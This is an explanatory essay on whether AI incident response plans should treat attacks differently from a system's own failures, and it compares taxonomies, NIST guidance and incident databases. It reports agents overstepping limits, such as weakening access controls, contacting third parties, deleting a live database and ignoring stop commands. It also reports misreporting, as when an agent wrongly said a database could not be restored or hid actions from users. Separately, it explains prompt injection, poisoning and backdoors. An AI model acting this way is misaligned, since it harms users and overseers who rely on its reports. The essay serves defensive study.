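# Should AI incident response plans separate attacks from the system's own failures?

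## What are adversarial and emergent failures, and what does a containment plan do?

AI incident response means noticing that an AI system is doing harm, stopping it, repairing the damage and making a repeat less likely. It takes most of its vocabulary from computer security, where teams write an incident response plan in advance so that they don't have to improvise during an incident. Security teams mostly expect an incident to have an attacker behind it. AI systems also do harm without an attacker, so the organisations that run them have to decide whether one plan can cover both cases.

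Suppose a company uses an office agent, a language model that can read its documents and send email on its own. On Monday the agent emails a folder of confidential contracts to an address outside the company because a supplier's PDF contained an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI assistant to forward the contracts there. On Thursday it emails the same folder to another outside address, but this time nobody has planted an instruction. An employee asked it to "share the contracts with Dana", meaning Dana in the legal department, and the agent picked a Dana from the address book who works for a customer. The security dashboard shows the same entry for both days, an outbound email from the agent's account to an external recipient with forty confidential attachments.

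Both incidents are invented but plausible. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a collection of security tests for AI agents, includes cases similar to each. In 22 tasks, an honest user asks for a reasonable email, upload or shared document, and the material the agent attaches contains plain-text passwords. In another 100 tasks, the user is also honest, but an attacker controls the contents of a document. In one of these, the agent follows a planted handoff note and turns a local draft into an outgoing email.

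Monday's leak is an adversarial failure, meaning that a person or group caused it by acting against the system. Nobody directed Thursday's leak, which is an emergent failure because it arose from the way the system itself works.

### How attackers make an AI system fail

The white text in the PDF is a prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the document as one run of text, and it cannot reliably identify which parts carry authority. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines the attack by this mixing of untrusted input with a more trusted party's prompt. It classifies the attack as indirect when the attacker sends the model nothing directly but controls something it will read, such as a web page or an attachment.

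In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by controlling part of the training data. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, gives the example of fake reviews slipped into a dataset so that a model favours certain products. The same tampering can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a small square of white pixels in an image or a secret phrase that makes a filter pass harmful text as safe. Ordinary testing will probably miss a backdoor because ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger. Unlike the cause of Monday's leak, which is in a document that someone can find and delete, the cause of a backdoor is in the model and may be months old by the time anyone sees its effect.

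### How AI systems fail on their own

Uncertainty is the most familiar source of emergent failure, and researchers usually divide it into two kinds. The first is noise in the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra training lets a model predict heads with better than 50% confidence. The second is a gap in what the model has learned. A model trained mainly on English has such a gap when it is given a language with little written material, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that more multilingual data would narrow it. The two Danas don't fit neatly into either kind, because further training would not reveal which Dana the employee meant, but asking the employee would. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split "too crude" for language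 models, partly because a vague prompt and gaps in the model's knowledge can both contribute to the same answer.

A model can also skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always led to the coin during training.

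Their definition separates goal misgeneralization from incompetence. An agent misgeneralizes when it earns little of the intended reward in a new setting because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare the probability that a goal-directed agent would produce the agent's path with the probability that an unoptimised policy would. Misgeneralization requires the intended reward to be low and the first probability to be higher on average. The distinction matters to an incident team because a system in this state does not crash or throw errors, so alarms built to catch malfunctions may not go off. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

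In reward hacking, the score itself is flawed, unlike in CoinRun, where the score was correct but the agent learned the wrong lesson from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. Reward hacking can do a lot of damage over a long task because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

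Other failures don't come from any single model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several AI systems automatically compete for a shared resource, such as energy or the available cash in a financial market, and drain it before people can intervene. Runaway loops inside a single agent have already been found in real projects. A loop can start when a tool call fails and the agent's code retries without limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 68 confirmed endless loops in 47 of them, less than 1% of the projects.

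Failures that resemble an attack seem to be far easier to provoke. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks with ordinary obstacles, such as a missing file, a web page that no longer exists or a permission error. No input was malicious. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, about 65%, the agent took at least one action of medium or high severity, such as probing systems it had no reason to access, weakening access controls or disclosing private content. In half of these cases it did not tell the user. One agent system, faced with a missing web page, contacted third parties without authorisation in 65 of 120 runs. These are not rates for everyday use, since every run contained an obstacle by design. The pattern also occurs outside the laboratory. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that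 could not find its configuration file, gathered the computer's stored variables instead and leaked live passwords.

One of Jha and colleagues' trial runs shows how such a failure can set off the wrong response. They asked an agent for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. The agent then read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories, including one that held a well-known safety test with requests for bioweapon instructions. Although nobody had attacked anything or asked for a weapon, OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the case eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

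### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Writers on AI risk use the word "adversarial" for at least three situations, often without saying which they mean. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks on the AI, and they don't cover inaccuracy and other flaws that can occur without an attacker.

Others mean a person using AI to attack somebody else, for instance by having it write phishing emails. The Coalition for Secure AI lists AI-assisted attacks alongside data poisoning in a single classification of AI incidents. But when the AI works as built, such an attack is misuse, and there is no system failure to contain. Jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety restrictions, involves both kinds of attack, because the user first attacks the AI and then uses it against a third party. It belongs with the adversarial failures because a jailbroken model no longer works as built.

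In the last meaning, the AI itself is the adversary. Gruetzemacher defines adversarial loss of control as an AI intentionally seeking to undermine human control, and contrasts it with accidental loss of control, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "AI self-attacks" for systems that turn against the infrastructure hosting them. An AI that resisted shutdown without an outsider's prompting would be adversarial by Gruetzemacher's definition and an emergent failure by the one given earlier. From here on, "adversarial" means an attacker acting on the AI unless stated otherwise.

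Even with that definition, many incidents will not fit neatly into either category. An office agent that can send out contracts without approval was likely to send one by mistake eventually, even if Monday's attacker had not made it do so first. A mixed-cause incident is one in which an attacker exploits, triggers or amplifies a weakness that could also have caused a failure without an attack.

### The response cycle

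Response plans follow a cycle that security teams settled on long before language models: prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, recover and learn. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance, spreads these stages over six broader functions. It recommends sharing lessons as soon as they appear, because recovery now often takes weeks or months rather than a day or two. The older stage names are still easier to use when following a single incident.

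For the office agent, preparation means listing every agent and what it can reach, keeping logs of its prompts, outputs and tool use, and deciding who may switch it off. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer does it. The company detects the incident from the dashboard line, if it has a dashboard. Drawing on its own response work, Microsoft warns that many organisations do not yet monitor AI behaviour and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

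Containment stops further harm before anyone has removed the cause. Microsoft's rule is to contain first and investigate in parallel, aiming to reduce active harm within the first hour. Eradication then removes the cause. In Monday's case, that means removing the PDF, any memory the agent kept of it, and the route by which a stranger's text could direct an email. Thursday's case has no intruder, and the fix might be a rule that the agent must ask when two contacts share a name. Recovery restores the service, preferably in steps. A model may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow, so one passed test is weak evidence that the fix works, and Microsoft advises monitoring for a long time under varied conditions. In the learning phase, the team uses the findings to improve its preparation.

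Software can run much of this cycle too. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks for an incident after each step an agent takes, carries out preset containment and recovery actions, and then has the agent derive a rule to block similar plans in later tasks.

### The tools of containment

Responders have roughly six tools for containing an AI system, and each leaves something untouched.

| Tool | What responders do | What it leaves in place |
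|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent | Halt the process and freeze its queue of tasks | Everything it has already sent or changed |
| Cutting its tools | Switch off email, file access or code execution, but let the model go on answering | Harmful or false answers |
| Revoking credentials | Cancel the keys and passwords that the agent uses | Data already copied, and the cause |
| Rolling back the model | Return to an earlier version | Planted text in documents, memory or plugins |
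| Isolating the network | Block outgoing traffic and cut off affected machines | Damage inside the isolated part |
| Human approval | Make a person confirm each risky action | Mistakes that the reviewer misses |

Several of these work before anyone knows what went wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends the same first steps for a leak, an unauthorised action or a serious anomaly: revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, freeze queues and take a snapshot of the agent's environment for investigators. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that cutting off credentials and traffic works even while the location of a hidden compromise is unknown, and cautions that replacing the model may not end the incident. Both papers focus on attacks, and both give advice rather than measurements. The reasoning also applies to the system's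 own failures, because an agent without a working email password cannot send the contracts, whether a stranger or a misreading prompted it to try.

Other measures assume that responders already know the cause. The Coalition for Secure AI also lists blocking the offending user or network address, which does nothing on Thursday, when the only user involved is an employee with an ordinary request. It advises responders to focus containment on the specific attack vector, which they can do only if there is one and they have found it. It also asks them to make forensic copies before they contain anything, which is hard to reconcile with the first-hour target.

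The available tools depend on who is responding. The developer that trained the model can roll it back or retrain it. The deployer, here the company running the office agent, can pause the agent, cut its tools and revoke its credentials, but usually cannot alter the model. An affected outsider, such as the supplier whose contracts are now in a stranger's inbox, does not control the model or the agent and can only protect its own systems and press the other two to act. Each may need a plan, and must write it before knowing what kind of incident will come. Gruetzemacher would split the plan at containment, with automatic cut-offs for accidents and authorised, step-by-step escalation against an adversary, though his adversary is the AI. Microsoft's contain-first rule makes no such split. At which stage, if any, should the plan branch on cause?

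## How do taxonomies and official guidance draw the line?

A plan that handles incidents differently depending on their cause needs a rule for sorting them, and no rule is universally used yet. Since 2019, researchers and officials have sorted AI failures by whether somebody meant harm, by what the failure damaged, by whether the AI was the target or the source, and most recently by whether anybody directed the AI to act as it did. These tests mostly produce the same classification for a simple hack or a simple mistake, but not for jailbreaks, careless users or criminals who use a working product. A response team is likely to encounter all three.

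### Intentional and unintentional failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, catalogues attacks and accidents together to give software developers, security responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. It calls a failure intentional when an active adversary tries to subvert the system, for instance to make it misclassify an image or to steal the underlying algorithm. A failure is classed as unintentional when the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The catalogue has eleven intentional failures, including data poisoning and backdoors, and six unintentional ones, including reward hacking and incomplete testing.

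For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record which of three security properties it breaks: confidentiality (only authorised people can see the data and the model), integrity (only authorised people can change them) or availability (authorised people can use the system when they need it). Security teams already use these properties. The paper also records whether the attacker violates the usual technical limits on access, and in seven of the eleven attacks the attacker does not. For example, an attacker can add noise to an X-ray image so that the model reads a normal scan as abnormal. The attacker has only sent the system an image, as any legitimate user would, so an alarm designed to detect break-ins would probably miss the attack.

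The six accidents get much less detail. Each attack is listed with a security property, but every accident has the same entry, "safety of the system". The practical results that Siva Kumar and colleagues report include procedures only for attacks. Microsoft's engineers got a threat model to work through before deploying a machine-learning system, and its responders got a standard process for classifying newly discovered weaknesses. A severity scale lets those weaknesses trigger playbooks like those for ordinary software flaws.

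Intent also separates failures that look alike. Noise in an image is a "perturbation attack" if someone added it deliberately and a "common corruption" if it came from fog or a poor camera. The model may make the same mistake in both cases, and a responder may not be able to tell them apart from the image and the wrong answer alone. Even so, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, kept the same two headings from its 2021 white paper, with data poisoning under one and user error under the other.

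Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, keeps the two headings but asks whose intention it was. She works at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, and derived her scheme from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on news reports. It has six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Heading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Intentional | The developer builds the system to do harm |
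| AI misuse | Intentional | A user turns a legitimate system to a harmful purpose |
| Attacks on AI systems | Intentional | An attacker makes the system misbehave |
| AI failures | Unintentional | The system makes errors, malfunctions or shows bias |
| Failures of human oversight | Unintentional | The people checking the system miss or accept its mistakes |
| Integration harm | Unintentional | A working system does damage because of where somebody put it |

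The last two have no counterpart in the 2019 catalogue, and responders can't fix either by repairing the model alone. One of Hoffmann's oversight cases concerns an English test for immigrants to the UK. The testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for someone else, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but staff still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas based on those results. Rolling back the software would have left the same reviewers in place. In a case of integration harm, Starbucks used scheduling software that matched shifts to predicted customer numbers. The software worked as intended, and workers got hours that changed constantly and at short notice. Because there was no malfunction to contain, addressing the harm would have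 meant reconsidering the decision to schedule shifts this way.

Hoffmann then tried the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures played a part in 89, more than any other mechanism. In 48, she could not tell whether a user had misused a legitimate system or a developer had built a harmful one, because outsiders seldom know which model is inside a product. She also warns that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and that several mechanisms can operate at once. In borderline cases, she assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That default is sensible for a researcher classifying old incidents, but a response team that adopted it could leave an intruder connected to the system.

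She gives a practical reason for keeping the categories apart. A specific remedy can target an identifiable attacker or malicious user, whereas unintentional harm usually needs several remedies from several parties. But she is writing about preventing and reducing harm in general. Even if remedies should differ by cause over a year, they need not differ in the first hour of an incident.

### Security and safety failures in agents

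Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published the *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in 2025. The taxonomy relies less on intent and sorts failures by what they harm. A security failure compromises the agent system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure harms users or society, for instance when an agent gives some users worse service than others without being told to. The taxonomy also separates failures that are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from older problems that agents can make worse, such as hallucination (a model stating false things as fact).

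Most items on the security list involve an attacker, but incorrect permissions and "excessive agency" can do damage without one. Excessive agency means that an agent has more freedom to act than its task requires. An agent with too much access can delete a customer's records because somebody tricked it or because it misread a request, and the excess access is a security weakness in both cases.

This helps with incidents that have mixed causes, because a responder can name the weakness before working out whether anyone exploited it. It also means a responder can't tell from the label "security failure" whether to look for an intruder.

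### AI as target and AI as source

In its AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to include AI in incident response standards and practices. For a workshop in May 2026, NIST described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk" and gave each role its own session. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which introduced the workshop, proposes two categories that follow the same division.

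The first category, "AI under attack", covers incidents in which an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, through means such as prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. The AI is described as the object of these incidents and as the subject of those in the second category, "misuse or malfunction", which covers harm from an AI's use or failure when nobody has compromised its security. Examples of the second category include a criminal using a model to help create a bioweapon, hallucination, reward hacking and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions.

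NIST therefore puts a would-be bioterrorist and a chatbot that invents a fact in the same class. This has some logic, because in both cases the harm goes from the AI to people outside it, and a team guarding the AI against intruders might never see it. The Coalition for Secure AI made the opposite choice and listed AI-assisted attacks beside data poisoning. NIST's pairing is awkward for containment. The model's provider can suspend the would-be bioterrorist's account and keep the records for the police, but an invented fact involves no offender to suspend, and the next honest user may get the same answer.

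Some cases fit both categories, including jailbreaks that lead to misuse. Different forms of copying a model also appear in both lists. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack, but training an uncensored version from a model's outputs as misuse.

They proposed a separate workstream for each category. One would update existing cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI, and the other would write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. They did not present this as settled, and on one slide they asked whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different.

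### The October 2026 guidance on control incidents

Five months later, NIST published a much more exact test in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the main concern is models that are not yet deployed or that have reduced safeguards. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

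The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where Raunak and Cihon had written "AI". This is mostly a change of name. The agencies say an SI agent system typically consists of at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools, a definition that doesn't require superhuman ability. The office agent that emailed the contracts would qualify. The title of the May event had also changed from "AI" to "SI" by the time NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the event's final report.

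A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits must define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. This definition is narrower than the May proposal's definition of malfunction. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose has malfunctioned, but it hasn't caused a control incident unless it also broke one of its operator's limits.

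Most of the sorting depends on the word "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies explain in a footnote that actions resulting from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentional backdoor count as instructed. Monday's leak, in which the agent obeyed white text in a stranger's PDF, is therefore not a control incident under their definition, although in everyday language the agent escaped its operator's control.

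Thursday's leak probably meets the definition, if forty contracts count as significant, because nobody told the agent to write to the Dana on the customer's side. The definition also groups a confused agent with one that deliberately works against its operator, as long as nobody directed either.

An operator who applies this test during an incident has to establish that no attacker was involved. If investigators find a planted instruction, the action was instructed, but if they find nothing, the action may have been uninstructed or they may have missed a backdoor.

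The footnote also leaves some room for mixed causes, since the agencies write only that an instructed action is not the "primary cause" of a control incident. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction telling an agent to fetch one file, and the agent finds the folder locked and weakens access controls for the whole company to get it, which nobody asked it to do. The definition doesn't settle whether the primary cause is the planted instruction or the agent's decision to weaken the controls.

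The definition also leaves out ordinary users. It mentions the operator and adversaries, but an employee or customer who gives an agent a foolish order may be neither. Under a literal reading, the agent's obedience would then count as uninstructed, which is surely not what the agencies meant.

The recommended practices depend less on the distinction than the definition does. They are organized into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report), and the agencies tie many of them to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. The agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access its task needs, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to quickly block or terminate its activity. All of these would have helped against Monday's attacker too. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk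 of a control incident without becoming one, and they want the rapid stop to work for near-misses too. An operator can therefore use it before anyone has shown that a control incident took place.

The preparation does differ when the agent itself is the hazard. The agencies advise operators to state the task's limits clearly in the agent's instructions, to restrict communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate without permission, and to watch for ways someone or something could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Operators should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A plan written only for outside attackers could easily leave out these precautions.

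In another footnote, the agencies distinguish control incidents, which have an AI system as their source, from cybersecurity incidents, which have a system or information as their target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's system without being directed to. A control incident can also have nothing to do with computer security. The agencies mention agents that move physical equipment or make payments without authorisation.

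Most of the advice is for the organisation that runs the agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response services, so he has both experience of the question and a commercial interest in it. His complaint seems fair as a description of the document's audience. The document does recommend that operators create a channel for affected third parties to report incidents, and one of its ten practices is to coordinate with those parties. But these are duties for the operator, and they don't give a plan to a company that finds somebody else's agent in its network.

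The agencies do not appear to have replied as of 5 December. CISA has separately issued guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks, which *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on the same day as Parnes's article. The guidance is for government agencies and critical infrastructure under attack, so it comes closer to what he wants, although it covers attackers rather than stray agents. A victim may not know at first whether it is dealing with an attacker or a stray agent.

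Since the May workshop, NIST has published one relevant draft, a new edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks. The draft, published on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, still covers only attacks. The first workstream was meant to update NIST's main incident response guidelines, but that update was still to come when NIST announced the workshop report on 2 November. For the second workstream, the October guidance covers actions that agents take without instruction, but not misuse or the everyday errors of deployed chatbots.

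### Three incidents in five schemes

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had gotten it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it.

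In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism, reporting on Binance's investigation, described months of preparation that included fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own.

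Siva Kumar and colleagues classified Tay themselves. The other entries in this table come from applying each scheme's definitions to the incident.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Tay | Replit | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intent | Intentional (poisoning) | Unintentional (closest to "side effects") | Intentional |
| Hoffmann | Whose intent, then where the fault was | Attack, or misuse by users | AI failure | Attack, or misuse |
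| Microsoft's agent taxonomy | Security property broken, or harm to people | Security | Security (excessive agency) and safety (misread instructions) | Security |
| Raunak and Cihon | Role of the AI | AI under attack | Malfunction | AI under attack, or misuse |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Cause: who directed the action | Not a control incident | Control incident, if Lemkin counts as the operator | Not a control incident |

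Tay is harder to classify than it seems beside the other two cases because, as Siva Kumar and colleagues point out, its attackers needed only to be users of the platform. They corrupted the bot by talking to it, as Microsoft had invited people to do. Hoffmann discusses a similar campaign in which antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens so that Google's image search would return them for "Jewish baby stroller". She calls that misuse because the groups exploited how the search engine normally works. By the same reasoning, Tay could be misuse. It is also a good candidate for a mixed-cause incident, since a bot that learned from strangers in public could have picked up something offensive without any campaign.

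The Binance entries depend on how the hackers took over the tool. If they fed it text that made it disobey its owner, they attacked the AI. If they logged in with a stolen employee account and gave it the kind of orders it was built to accept, the tool worked as designed and this part of the theft was misuse. Binance would need to find the text and close its route to the tool in the first case, and cancel the account in the second.

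None of the schemes treats the Replit incident as an attack on the agent, but they classify it differently. The agent taxonomy counts part of it as a security failure, so a security team might handle the response. The May proposal counts it as a malfunction, a category NIST assigned to the other workstream. The October definition applies to limits set by the operator, but here the customer set the limit and Replit ran the agent, so the definition may not cover the incident.

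The schemes disagree most about a fourth case, in which a criminal gets an unmodified chatbot to write convincing phishing emails. The 2019 catalogue has no obvious place for it, because nobody has subverted the system. Hoffmann puts it with attacks under intentional harm, while Raunak and Cihon put it with hallucination. It isn't a control incident, because the chatbot has not broken out of anything. One response team could classify the case as a deliberate attack and another as an AI-induced incident, and each could cite a published scheme.

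### What a responder can observe

The security property is the easiest of these criteria to observe. On both Monday and Thursday, the office agent's dashboard shows a loss of confidentiality within seconds, so a responder knows what to protect before finding out what happened.

Outgoing messages, deleted records and payments show that the AI agent was the source of the harm, but they don't show whether it was also a target, as it was on Monday. Finding that out requires logs of the agent's inputs and someone to search them.

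Establishing whether anyone directed the action takes even longer. A planted instruction in the logs can settle the question quickly, but it stays open until responders find one. Intent is harder still to establish because responders may never identify the person involved. Even with the PDF, the company would not know whether the supplier wrote the hidden text or someone else tampered with the supplier's file.

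NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote in their October footnote, avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't mention an attacker. It covers an occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", as well as violations of security policies. Both of the office agent's leaks would meet this definition, so the company could start its response on either day without first deciding whether there had been an attack.

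## What do incident databases show about the two kinds?

A division by cause can be tested on real incidents. Several organisations have collected hundreds or thousands of them, mostly from news reports, but few directly record whether there was an attacker. The closest labels group attacks on AI with misuse, and there is little evidence on how reliable those labels are.

The AI Incident Database, the source of Hoffmann's cases, takes reports from the public and adds others that its editor finds. By late 2026, its *AI agent systems* page listed incidents with ID numbers above 1,800. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the database's reports and label the incidents by cause, risk and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*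 (2025), which relies on an automatic search of the news. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, searched the news in a similar way on a larger scale, mainly in English and Chinese. Only Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, limited their collection to AI agents, which they define to include self-driving vehicles.

| Collection | Size | How entries get in | Field for cause or intent |
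|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbered past 1,800 | Public submissions and an editor's research | Optional technical cause, "known" or "potential" |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 incidents | Taken from the AI Incident Database | Intentional, unintentional or other |
| OECD monitor | About 17,000 incidents and hazards (September 2026) | Automatic news search | None |
| RiskNet | 54,386 incidents | Automatic news search, plus older databases | Intentional or unintentional |
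| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records (September 2026) | Search of 17 kinds of source, with human checks | Four classes, one of them only for events without an adversary |

### Known and probable causes

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

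The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme records causes the most carefully. An annotator chooses a technical cause, marks it "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the failure or "potential" if it probably did, and attaches the supporting passage from the news report. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists generalization failure, where a model performs badly in situations unlike its training, as a known cause in 68 incidents and a potential cause in 24. A limited dataset is the most common potential cause, with 26 incidents, but isn't among the five most common known causes. This is unsurprising, since a reporter can see that a system failed but usually can't inspect its training data.

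The scheme is less helpful for finding attackers. The second most common known cause, "unsafe exposure or access" (47 incidents), is a weakness a system can have whether or not anyone exploits it.

The database's standard record lists a developer, a deployer and the parties harmed, so attackers and owners can both appear as deployers. The government of North Korea is listed as a deployer in the Binance theft. Alexey Grigorev is listed as a deployer in a separate incident, in which a coding agent he was running reportedly deleted the database and snapshots of DataTalks.Club, a course platform.

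The editor's own groupings are just as broad. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) put 11 of the 148 incidents added between May and July under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. One was an emergent failure, at least as reported, in which an agent tried to delete the emails of a Meta safety director and ignored her commands to stop. Another was adversarial. Someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

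### What "intentional" includes

The MIT scheme has a field for intent. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 560 of the 988 labeled incidents (57%) are unintentional, 416 (42%) are intentional and 12 (1%) are "other". The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the incidents in the newer set of 1,600 are intentional, and that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

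An incident counts as intentional if the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can be anyone's, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean more attacks on AI. The main cause is labeled as a human in 281 of the 988 incidents, an AI in 699 and something else in 8. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have an AI as their main cause, because only 289 incidents have either of the other two labels. A response team could not assume that any of those 127 involved an intruder.

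Much of the remainder is probably misuse. The largest risk category among the 988 incidents is "malicious actors and misuse", with 283, and its most common type is fraud, such as a scammer cloning a voice with a working voice generator. Attacks on AI systems come under "privacy and security", which has only 76 incidents and also includes accidental leaks. In the larger tracker, systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of all incidents, so the rise in intentional harm may largely reflect deepfakes.

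RiskNet uses almost the same categories and gives a more useful comparison. About 9% of its risk-type labels are for security vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them, and about 20% are for a lack of capability or robustness. But the security category can include vulnerabilities that nobody exploited.

The "other" label on the MIT page is for incidents where the intent is unclear or could be read as either intentional or unintentional. Mixed-cause incidents should appear there, so 12 out of 988 incidents is suspiciously few. They may be that rare, but it seems more likely that the language model usually labels them as one or the other.

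The OECD's monitor has no field for intent, which avoids the problem. Its entries list details such as the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and how independently the AI acted. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident can come from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, which covers attacks, misuse and accidents. Any judgement about cause is in a short rationale written by a language model. The rationale in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* attributes the hack to a malfunction. The total of about 17,000 entries also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One hazard entry from September 2026 is about a bank's chief executive warning of job cuts.

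### Do people agree on the labels?

None of these projects has published how often two people working separately agree on intent or on whether there was an attacker. The existing agreement figures cover several labels at once or compare a model's labels with people's.

Zhang and colleagues asked two experts to label each of 2,285 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

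κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two labels are equally common, annotators who agree 87% of the time get a kappa of (0.87 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.74. The experts' kappa was also 0.74, which is fairly good, but the paper gives one value for the whole exercise rather than separate values for intent, subject and risk level. A language model had filled in the labels before the experts saw them, which probably brought their answers closer together.

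Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models reproduced the experts' final labels for intent. The model they used on the full dataset was right 78% of the time. If it did equally well on all 54,386 incidents, it gave more than 11,000 of them the wrong intent. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.54. A gap like this between accuracy and F1 usually means a model does well on the common label and badly on the rarer one.

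In a smaller test by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reported in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers separately labelled 10 incidents from the reports on them, then agreed on final labels. Eight language models labelled the same incidents. On the causal labels, every model matched the final labels more often than the reviewers had matched each other.

The comparison favours the models, because a compromise between two reviewers is often easier to match than either reviewer. The causal score also combines intent with two other labels, one of which is whether the harm came before or after the system's release. Around 98% of the tracker's incidents came after release, so "after" is nearly always the right answer. The study covers only 10 incidents, and the team rightly calls it a pilot.

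The reviewers also had to rely only on the reports in the database. This made the comparison with the models fair, since they had the same material, but it means the study measured whether people read a news story the same way. If a newspaper mistook an attack for a glitch, two careful reviewers would agree on the wrong cause.

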